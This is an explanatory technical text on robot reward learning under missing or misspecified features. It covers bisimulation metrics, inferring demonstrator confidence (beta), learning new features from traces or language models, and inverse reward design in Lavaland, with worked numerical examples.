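In the earlier lawn robot example, the owner's true rewards are 0 for pavement and turf, -1 for grass and -10 for the flower bed. Suppose there are two gates, A and B, each with a straight path and a longer path around to a paved porch. The longer path crosses a strip of grass at both gates. The straight path crosses turf at gate A and the flower bed at gate B. The owner therefore goes straight at gate A and around at gate B.

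From the turf and from the flower bed, every action leads to the porch. Their transitions are identical, so the Wasserstein term is zero and only the rewards are left:

d(turf, flower bed) = c_R × |r(turf) - r(flower bed)|

The gates have equal rewards and differ only in what lies straight ahead, so d(A, B) = c_T × d(turf, flower bed). The table gives both distances for γ = 0.9, with each reward first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two wrong rewards come from the earlier table of surfaces, where both fitted the robot's data perfectly.

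| Reward used to build the metric | Turf | Flower bed | Distance between the surfaces | Distance between the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's true reward | 0 | -10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Greenness only | -1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Equal weights on greenness and softness | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The greenness reward has the preference backwards but still gives the right distances, because the metric uses only the size of a difference in reward. A designer who knows that two surfaces differ in value, and by how much, doesn't need to know which is better.

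Under the equal-weights reward, the distance between the two gates is zero. Suppose the owner demonstrates going straight at three gates like A and going round at one gate like B. All four count as the same state, so the classifier goes straight at every gate by three votes to one, including the one where the owner went round. Each trip over the flowers is 8.1 units worse than the grass would have been. The value bound still holds for the equal-weights reward, under which both gates are worth the same, but it doesn't apply to the owner's reward, under which they differ by 0.9.

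This failure can at least be detected, because the data contain different actions for supposedly identical states. If all the demonstrations had come from gates like A, they would contain no such conflict.

Even the true distance isn't enough, because the designer still has to choose how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. With a Gaussian kernel and a length scale of 0.5, a demonstration at gate A counts for 98% of a full vote at gate B, so the three votes for going straight win again.

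### A metric without the owner's reward

Reward learning exists because the owner's reward is unknown, but the metric requires a reward. Leaving rewards out of the formula puts all states at distance zero, because the iteration starts from d = 0 and only differences in reward can move it from there. In their four-state example, Ferns and colleagues note that all the states are bisimilar if the one positive reward is set to 0.

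A designer could instead compare the probabilities of reaching each particular next state. The turf and the flower bed would still be at distance zero, since both lead to the porch, even though the owner cares about the difference between them. The owner would treat two gates the same way if they opened onto different squares of the same turf, but this measure would put them as far apart as differences in transitions allow. A learner could then infer little about one gate from a demonstration at the other.

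If the metric is built from a reward that IRL has already inferred, such as the equal-weights reward, the computational saving is lost and any error in that reward carries over into the distances.

A more cautious option is to compute the metric for every reward the owner might have and keep the largest distance for each pair of states. The value bound then holds for all of those rewards. But if the reward could be anything between 0 and 1, some candidate gives one state 1 and the other 0, so every two states are at least 0.1 apart and no two merge. Because turf and flower bed have identical transitions, their values can still differ by no more than one step's reward, but in this garden that reward can be -10.

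Restricting the candidates to weighted sums of known features lets states merge again, but it also brings back the problem of missing features.

Melo and Lopes (2013) work directly with candidate rewards. They draw a large sample, compute the best actions under each reward, and raise the probability of those whose best actions match the expert's. The learner then asks the expert what to do in the states where the answer would be most informative. If some candidates penalise flowers and others don't, the best action at gate B depends on the candidate, so gate B is a good place to ask. However, the sample must contain a reward that separates the two gates, so this method also fails when the relevant feature is missing.

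### Distances that a network can learn

Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, a single bad action can increase the distance between two states even if no sensible agent would take it. The distance of 0.09 between the gates allows their values to differ by 9 on the owner's scale, but the true difference is 0.9. The excess comes entirely from the possibility of driving over the flowers. Castro and Precup call this the metric's "pessimism" in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (2010). They used bisimulation distances to decide which actions to carry over from a small task to a large one, and variants that reduced the pessimism gave better results.

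Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, ties the metric to one policy π instead. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula as

d_π(s, s′) = |r_π(s) - r_π(s′)| + γ × W(P_π(s), P_π(s′))

where r_π and P_π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows π. Under the owner's policy, the two gates are now 0.9 apart on the owner's scale, exactly the difference in their values. If each state leads to a single next state, W is simply the distance between the two next states, and no sand-moving problem remains. This makes it practical to train a neural network to estimate the distance from experience.

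The on-policy version has a drawback for imitation because it no longer compares actions, only outcomes. Suppose the owner didn't mind grass at all. Going straight at gate A and round at gate B would then have equally good results, so the on-policy distance between the gates would be zero. A robot that copied the action from gate A to gate B would drive over the flowers, even though the designer had built the metric from the true reward and policy.

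When transitions are random, the Wasserstein distance is again hard to compute. *MICo* (2021) replaces it with the average distance between two next states drawn independently, one from each distribution, which is easy to estimate from samples. The resulting distance still bounds differences in value under the policy, but independent draws give some states a positive distance from themselves. In the earlier example, two draws from s land in different states half the time, and u and v are 10 apart under MICo, so s is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 away from itself.

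In practice, the networks learn a reduced distance, which is the distance between two states minus the average of their self-distances. For s and t this gives 4.5 - (4.5 + 4.32)/2 = 0.09, but their values differ by 0.9. The reduced distance violates the value bound by a factor of ten, even with the correct reward and exact arithmetic.

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the reduced distance works anyway. They define a kernel that measures how similarly two states behave, and prove that it induces the same distance. This distance plus an extra term bounds the difference in value between two states. They also prove that a finite list of numbers per state can reproduce the distance with little distortion, which is necessary for a network to represent it. Castro and colleagues warn that a metric smaller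 than the true difference in value can lead a network to place dissimilar states close together. A metric built from the wrong reward carries the same risk, and no extra term in the bound accounts for it, because the proofs concern only the reward used to define the kernel.

### A maze where only one coordinate matters

These metrics are most useful when the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Two camera images of the same stretch of road, one under a clear sky and one under clouds, differ in many of their pixels. A Gaussian kernel on pixels would treat the cloudy road as unfamiliar. If clouds affect neither the reward nor the driving, the bisimulation distance between the two images is zero, and whatever the learner knows about one applies to the other. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* makes this argument for learned representations, where merging states that function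 alike encourages the network to ignore noise and distractors. *Metrics and Continuity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares three metrics on a five-state MDP. One isolates every state and so can't generalise, another groups them all together and loses accuracy, and a metric based on long-term dynamics falls between the two.

The same property discards anything that the training reward leaves out. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested this in a two-dimensional maze where the agent observed its x and y coordinates and five dimensions of random noise. They used the code of a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues, which trains a network to give each state a list of numbers, so that the distance between two states' lists matches the difference in reward plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next lists.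 They then measured how much the network's output varied along each input dimension to find out what it had kept.

With a reward equal to minus the distance from a goal at (10, 10), the representation responded strongly to both coordinates and much less to the noise. It became much less sensitive to y when the reward was changed to minus the distance from a target value of x, ignoring y.

The formula predicts this. Two positions with the same x now have the same reward, and unless a wall blocks one of them, they lead to positions that also share the same x, so the distance between them is zero or close to it. Part of the effect may come from the data, since an agent with a different reward also explores the maze differently. In either case, a designer who reused this network to learn from someone who cares about y would start with y almost missing. No list of features would show the omission,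 because the network would have dropped y during training.

The experiment also weakens the case for using these metrics to filter out noise. When Bastankhah and colleagues made the noise correlated over time, the representation became significantly more sensitive to it. They prove that the coarsest exact bisimulation would ignore such noise, because it affects neither the reward nor the agent's movement. But the trained version predicts the next state, and correlated noise is predictable, so two states that differ only in noise get different predictions and end up apart in the representation.

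Their alternative uses no reward. They train an agent to maximize its influence over which states it reaches, and take the representation from a network that infers what the agent was trying to do. In the maze, a linear formula could recover both x and y from this representation almost perfectly, despite the noise. This suits a designer who doesn't yet know what the owner wants. But the method is meant to drop whatever the agent can't influence and doesn't need for predicting its own movements. A robot mower can't change the time of day and doesn't need it to predict how it will move, but the owner may well object to mowing at six in the morning.

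## A robot arm that lacks the feature its teacher cares about

If the owner switches the mower off every morning at six but lets it run at noon, this behaviour is evidence that the robot's features are missing something. Most reward learners can't use this evidence, because they only compare their candidate rewards with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to detect that none of its candidates fits well.

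The robot is a seven-joint arm that moves a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. It records three features of each trajectory: efficiency (the sum of squared velocities), the total distance from the table, and a penalty for coming within a set radius of a laptop. The person guiding the arm wants to keep the cup away from their own body. Distance to the body is not among the features, so no weights on these three can express this wish.

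### How a fixed β leads to a confident mistake

Bobu and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The cost of a trajectory ξ is θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) contains its three feature totals and θ contains the weights. The Boltzmann model becomes

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(-β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(-β θ·Φ(ξ′))

Most methods fix β in advance. A Bayesian learner then multiplies the prior probability of each θ by this likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the final probabilities don't show how small the likelihoods were.

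Suppose the arm has only three possible trajectories and two hypotheses, that the person cares only about the table or only about the laptop.

| Trajectory | Table cost | Laptop cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table, across the laptop | 0 | 4 |
| High above the table, around the laptop | 4 | 0 |
| Far from the person's body | 3 | 2 |

The person demonstrates the trajectory that stays far from their body. With β = 3, this trajectory has a probability of 0.25% if the person cares about the laptop and 0.012% if they care about the table. Both explanations fit the demonstration very poorly, but the laptop makes it about 20 times more likely, so a robot that started with equal priors now assigns 95% probability to the laptop. With β = 10, that rises above 99.99%. More demonstrations make the mistake worse. With β = 3, ten identical ones raise the odds in favor of the laptop to about ten trillion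 to one.

### Inferring β along with the weights

Bobu and colleagues treat β as a second unknown. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it after each demonstration:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Choices at β = 0 are random whatever the weights are, so with a low β the robot can also explain the behaviour as something that looks random in terms of the features it has. If its belief shifts towards low values of β, the probabilities of the different weights stay close to the prior. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence".

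In their experiments, β can take nine values from 0.01 to 100. If the robot in the example starts with equal belief in all nine, one demonstration raises its belief in the laptop hypothesis to only 53%, and 94% of its belief about β is then on values of 0.3 or less. After ten identical demonstrations, its belief in the laptop hypothesis is still only 59%.

β can be interpreted only if the weight vector θ has a fixed length. The formula depends only on the product of β and θ, so doubling θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. If θ could have any length, the robot could describe random-looking behaviour equally well with a low β or with a high β and tiny weights. Bobu and colleagues therefore require θ to have length 1, so that it expresses only the relative importance of the features. They let each weight be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gives 19 different vectors. The size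 of β still depends on the features' units, so what counts as "low" varies between tasks. They suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated trajectories.

The formula sums over a sample of 1,500 trajectories, each optimal for some randomly chosen weights. Bobu and colleagues admit they have no theoretical justification for this sample, though it worked well in practice.

### Perfect, noisy and unexplainable demonstrations

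Bobu and colleagues show the posterior in three cases. In the first, an optimiser computed the best trajectory for keeping the cup close to the table. The posterior peaked at the correct weights, (0, 1, 0), and at the highest available β. In the second, a person demonstrated the same preference. The posterior still peaked at the correct weights, but at a moderately high β, and it was more spread out.

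In the last case, the optimiser computed a trajectory that kept the cup away from the person's body. The posterior was concentrated at the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors. The demonstration was perfect for its purpose, so β was low because the robot lacked the relevant feature, not because the demonstrator lacked skill.

The right response to a low β depends on the task. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. It can also choose the trajectory with the lowest average cost under its belief, which amounts to following its prior when β is very low.

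### Twelve people with a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 12 people, who guided the real arm following different instructions. The robot used the same three features throughout.

| Instruction | Feature recorded? | Posterior from single demonstrations | Posterior from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high β for 10 of 12 people | Correct weights, β around 1 |
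| Avoid your body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more belief on the lowest β |
| Avoid your body, from another starting position | No | Laptop weights with high β for some people, low β for others | Low β, leaning slightly towards the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The method failed in the last two rows. From the other starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot confidently attributed these paths to the laptop feature. Only the paths that passed close to the laptop gave evidence against that explanation.

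In the table task, the robot had the right feature, but the demonstrations still fit its model poorly. The lowest-cost trajectory brings the cup down to the table immediately and then moves it sideways, whereas most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The method might therefore also give a low β for someone who treats similar trajectories as one option, as LESS assumes people do.

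They consider accidental explanations perhaps the biggest limitation, and the problem gets worse as the hypothesis space grows. Suppose the robot in the three-trajectory example also records closeness to a fruit bowl, and the demonstrated trajectory happens to have a cost of 0 on this feature while the other two have a cost of 4. With β free to vary, a single demonstration gives the fruit bowl 72% probability, and a second identical one raises that to 88%. Neither demonstration indicates that a feature is missing, and the robot would treat small deviations in later ones as noise.

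Moving the bowl between demonstrations would expose the error. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a richer hypothesis space needs more data, and more varied data, to detect that the space is wrong. This weakens the remedy of recording every feature that might matter, because a longer list makes a missing feature less likely but also harder to notice.

### Pushing the arm while it moves

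People can also correct a robot by pushing it during a task. The robot works out how the push would deform the rest of its planned trajectory, from ξ_R to ξ_D, and the usual method changes the weights in proportion to the change in features:

θ′ = θ - α(Φ(ξ_D) - Φ(ξ_R))

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose someone twists the robot's hand to level a tilted cup and pulls it down slightly in the process. If the robot doesn't record the cup's angle, it infers only that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

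Full inference over θ and β is too slow for a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² - ‖u\*‖²))

The vector u is the push and has k dimensions, λ is the penalty on effort, and u\* is the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. In a two-dimensional version with λ = 1, suppose only the downward part of a push affects the distance to the table. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives β̂ = 4. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways gives β̂ = 0.06, because most of the effort had no effect on the robot's feature values.

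The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. The lower that probability, the less the robot changes its weights, and at zero it leaves them unchanged. To calibrate this conversion, Bobu and colleagues had 12 other people push the arm to correct the cup's angle or its distance from the table or from the person. They then computed β̂ with different features on the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.002). The calibration therefore depended on examples where the researchers already knew whether a feature was missing.

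In the final user study, 12 people corrected a robot that either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each problem had one task in which the robot recorded the relevant feature and one in which it did not. Every participant tried both the usual update and the one with estimated β, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed everyone the desired trajectory beforehand so that they would all teach the same preference.

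When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's final trajectory significantly closer to the desired one in feature values (p = 0.001). The weights also changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the right feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, so the extra caution did no detectable harm.

Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with estimated β (p = 0.005), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). This makes sense, because a robot that ignores an attempt to level the cup avoids learning something false about the table but still leaves the cup tilted.

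### Teaching the robot a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use a low β as the signal to learn a new feature. Their method, FERL, works as follows:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.
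3. A small neural network learns a function φ from the robot's raw measurements to a number that should fall along every trace.
4. The robot adds φ to its list with a weight of 0, then goes back to the original correction and uses it to update the weights.

The network learns from pairs of states. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ in the same trace, the model gives the probability that s has more of the feature as

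P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training raises this probability for every such pair. It also pushes the starting states of different traces towards equal values, and likewise the end states. In the experiments a trace had 39 states on average, which gives 741 pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 pairs, plus 45 comparisons between starting states and 45 between end states. Traces also include states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as positions directly above the laptop.

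Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL, which trains a neural network reward on full demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward regardless of the amount of data. This held even when 12 novices taught FERL the feature by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, while deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm.

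*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) built rewards from up to three features that the robot had to learn from scratch. FERL still did better than deep IRL when experts taught the features, but it had no reliable advantage when novices did, perhaps because it is hard to show distances in three dimensions with a cursor. The researchers also told the novices which features to teach, but someone who is vaguely uncomfortable with how a robot moves may not know where to start a trace.

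A learned feature also depends on the network's inputs. When Bobu and colleagues gave the network both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so they trained each feature on only positions or only orientations. A person who knew roughly what the feature was therefore had to choose its inputs.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) show that traces can mislead a model even when it has suitable inputs. They placed a cup next to the laptop and supplied traces leading away from both. None of the models they tested, including FERL, learned that only the laptop mattered. They propose instead replaying the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the change can't be due to the cup. One of their models learned roughly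 the right feature from such edits, though FERL did not. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its inputs don't include whether a cup is open.

### Features from a language model

Instead of asking for traces, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, give a language model the person's demonstration, the robot's own best trajectory and a description of the task. The model names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot learns new weights and repeats the process until its trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. (Peng and colleagues call such features "under-specified", but they mean features that the robot's list lacks.)

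On a scale where 1 is optimal, the learned rewards scored 0.99 to 1.00 in three grid worlds with new goals, and 0.90 in a task where an arm had to avoid a laptop. However, the simulated robot decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide instead.

Sometimes a robot needs to broaden or remove features as well as add them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that can do all three in response to a spoken or written correction. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In the paper's grid-world tests, Peng and colleagues' method scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new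 feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one.

Broadening a feature itself assumes that the objects it covers are similar, and here that assumption comes from the language model. The robot will keep coffee away from phones and calculators even if no demonstration included either. Most people probably want this, but if the owner's phone were waterproof, the robot would take some unnecessary detours.

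### A recorded feature that the demonstrations leave open

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses underspecified features. In its example, someone teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot records this distance but can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or was busy with the cup. More demonstrations that focus on the laptop would settle how much weight to give the distance. If the robot didn't record the distance, no number of demonstrations could settle that weight.

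Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ))

Here θᵢ is a reward weight and βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ makes the demonstrations equally probable. The method, ASQ, looks for such features by computing how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, because features that people control carefully should vary little.

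Since some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers simulate demonstrators who either optimise or ignore each feature and record the typical variance in each case. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it observes. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, so that the robot doesn't ask pointless questions. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. When learning from these, it gives a high β to the named features and a low β to the rest, and it does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

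ASQ would misdiagnose the problem with the arm whose teacher wants the cup kept away from their body, because Merker and colleagues assume that the list of candidate features already contains what the person cares about. Demonstrations that avoid the body may vary in their distance to the table and the laptop, so the robot might ask about the laptop. The person could show that the laptop doesn't matter, but the robot would be no closer to learning about the body.

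Low variance can also mislead ASQ. If a feature never changed during the demonstrations, like the ice reading in the driving example, ASQ would tend to treat it as carefully controlled and not ask about it. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant during teaching as one cause of underspecification, but a test for high variance is poorly suited to finding them.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five targeted ones. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features, including in tests with four added irrelevant objects. The simulated people giving the demonstrations followed the same model that the robot assumed, in which a person either optimises a feature or ignores it completely.

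In the user study, 12 people gave new demonstrations to a real robot arm. Beforehand, they received no guidance, a view of the robot's current behaviour, or an explanation naming the neglected feature. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested whether the explanation was useful but not whether the robot could identify the feature itself.

| Guidance | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
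|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot's current behaviour | -0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The difference in reward was significant (p < 0.001), but the differences in workload and preference were not. The gain was small, about 2% of the range of rewards in the test set, and it depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot gave all features equal weight, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation helped mainly by justifying the assumption that people were paying attention to the named feature. It did also affect what people did, since most reported emphasising that feature, whereas people who only watched the robot often misidentified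 the problem.

### Asking people to choose instead

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up from October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. The robot starts with a normal distribution over the weights, based on the demonstrations. It then keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about underspecified ones and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. Next, it chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, the questions tend to be about those.

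Averaged over 20 simulated settings, the reward with this edited prior was 13.0% higher than with standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the robot carried a utensil past a person and a stove.

Telling people which feature to focus on had a drawback in these simulations. When only one feature was underspecified, performance rose at first and then fell as the questions continued. The simulated person judged only the named feature, so the answers gave no information about how to weigh it against the others. The length of the weight vector was capped at 1, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the other weights shrank.

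With 12 human participants and ten questions per task, the edited prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (both p < 0.001), and they worked better together than separately. The researchers again supplied the correct list of underspecified features. If the list wrongly includes a feature, the robot discards what it had correctly learned about that feature. Explanations also lowered participants' workload. Compared with the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study, these participants reported much less physical effort (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

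The researchers ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the distance to the cat was underspecified, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the edited prior did. With the stove, the problem was that the robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as fairly far away. Further questions could settle the weight on this feature, but the robot would still measure to the wrong point.

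## A reward written without lava and used where there is lava

Designers often skip demonstrations and write the reward themselves. They usually have particular situations in mind and adjust the numbers until the robot behaves well in those. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot should believe about such a reward in a new environment.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in a place with only dirt, grass and targets, and it works. The robot then goes to a place with lava, which Alice never thought about. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

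### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, but only in the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose both rewards are weighted sums of features, with written weights w̃ and true weights w. Let μ̃ be the expected feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. Then w·μ̃ measures how good that robot's behaviour really is, and the model of the designer is

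P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to writing a reward instead of choosing a trajectory. A high β means that the designer is good at it. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·μ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own feature totals μ.

Suppose the training park has one route across the grass and one around it, and half of the rewards Alice could write lead to each. If she truly prefers the route around by 2 units, then with β = 1 the probability that she writes a reward leading around the grass is 88%. If she truly prefers the route across by 2 units, that probability is 12%. A robot that considered these two preferences equally likely, and then received a reward leading around the grass, now assigns an 88% probability to Alice preferring the route around.

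IRD makes its own assumption about similarity, treating two written rewards as the same evidence if they produce the same feature totals in training. If the robot behaves the same way in the park whether Alice wrote -0.2 or -20 for grass, the choice of number makes no difference to what IRD infers.

The park contains no lava, so the lava entry of μ is 0 for every reward Alice could have written. A robot whose prior treats the weights as independent therefore learns nothing about lava, even if Alice wrote down a number for it. The same is true of the unreachable states in the first section.

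Z(w) is slow to compute because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a sample of the rewards the designer could have written. The second replaces Z(w) with the sum over trajectories from maximum-entropy IRL, raised to the power β. With the second, the robot in effect plans with Alice's reward in the training environment, counts the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them.

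### Planning for the worst sample

A posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the shortest route crosses one lava cell and going around lowers the total reward by 0.5. In five samples from the posterior, the reward of lava relative to dirt is -1.4, -0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.4. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell accepts that this is reasonable given what the robot believes. For all it knows, the unfamiliar terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. The case for caution is that some surprises are catastrophic, which the symmetric prior leaves out.

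Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst sample. Here the worst sample gives lava -1.4, so the robot goes around. The robot tends to be more cautious when it draws more samples. With a standard normal prior on lava, the lowest of 10 samples averages about -1.5, and the lowest of 1,000 averages about -3.2.

The robot can look for the worst sample once per route or separately at each step. Searching at each step is more pessimistic, since the worst sample for lava need not be the worst for grass. It also kept the robot off the lava much more reliably in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect the reason is that a search over whole routes needs a single sample that rates every terrain badly.

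Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If all routes have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so the constant can't be inferred from the evidence. Suppose one sample gives dirt 0.1 and lava 1, and another gives dirt 50.1 and lava 49. Lava is worse than dirt in the second sample, but the first has the lower reward for both terrains, so the planner uses only the first and picks lava. If we subtract the reward of dirt within each sample, dirt gets 0 in both and lava gets 0.9 and -1.1. Lava's worst case is now below dirt's, so the planner picks dirt. Hadfield-Menell recalls in the AXRP interview that the first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because of these constants.

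The reference point also determines what the robot does when it knows very little. It tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state, and tries to reproduce its training behaviour if the reference is the average features from training. Using the average features worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. The designer must therefore still choose the fallback behaviour, and the best choice may differ in places less like the training maps.

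### Four versions of Lavaland

The experiments use a grid map of 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and maps of 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass for testing. The researchers measured how often the robot's route touched lava, and compared a robot using IRD with one that takes the written reward literally.

In two of the four conditions, the robot sees terrain labels. In the other two, it gets 50 measurements per cell, drawn from a normal distribution that differs between terrains. In those two conditions, the designer wants a reward of +1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass, and forgets about lava.

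| Condition | What the written reward uses | Result for IRD |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, including one for lava | The labels | Avoids lava |
| Labels from two sensors that disagree about lava | Mainly one sensor | Enters lava less often than the literal robot |
| Raw measurements | A linear fit to 1,000 examples of known terrain | About as good as with labels |
| Trained classifier | The classifier's verdict: dirt, grass or target | Much worse, as for every method |

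In the two-sensor condition, both sensors classify every training cell correctly. When lava appears after training, the sensor that the written reward relies on classifies it as a target, and the other classifies it as grass. The literal robot may therefore head for the lava. Under IRD, a reward that relies on the other sensor is just as likely, so the cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors identify as a target.

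*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, reprints the bar charts. The charts have no printed values, but their scales go up to 40% of routes for the labelled conditions and 80% for the other two. For comparison, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to lava would touch it about 40% of the time if the lava cells were scattered independently.

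The classifier condition is the hardest because the classifier has no category for lava. It labels every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as target. The IRD robot still has the 50 measurements, but it has to use a weighted sum of them to explain behaviour that was based on the classifier's labels, and there may be no weighted sum that fits well.

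These results are somewhat favourable to IRD because the researchers chose their planning method by comparing six versions on the same two labelled tasks they later reported results on. The computer also drew the rewards at random in the labelled conditions and used the fixed numbers above in the others, so no person wrote a reward for the experiments.

### Lava has to look new

For a linear reward, we can work out when caution helps from the variance of the reward. In a cell with features φ, this variance is φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. If a recorded feature never varied in training, its weight keeps its prior variance, so the reward is uncertain in a cell where the feature takes a new value. An unrecorded feature has no weight, so it adds nothing to the variance.

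Suppose each weight has an independent standard normal prior, and training has fixed the rewards of the known terrains at +1, 0.1 and -0.2. A cautious robot subtracts two standard deviations from its predicted reward.

| What the robot records in a lava cell | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lava feature that was always 0 in training | 0 | 1 | -2 |
| "Target" on one sensor, "grass" on the other | 0.4 | 1 | -1.6 |
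| The same features as dirt | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the second row, training determines only the sum of the two sensors' weights for each terrain, so the robot expects each sensor to account for half of the target's reward and half of the grass's. This gives an expected reward of 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4. The sensors never disagreed in training, so the robot is uncertain about the reward when they do. In the last row, the sensor readings are all familiar from training, and the robot treats lava as dirt however cautious it is.

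The ice reading in the earlier driving example also belongs in the first row, unless the learner sets its relevance to zero, as GPIRL did.

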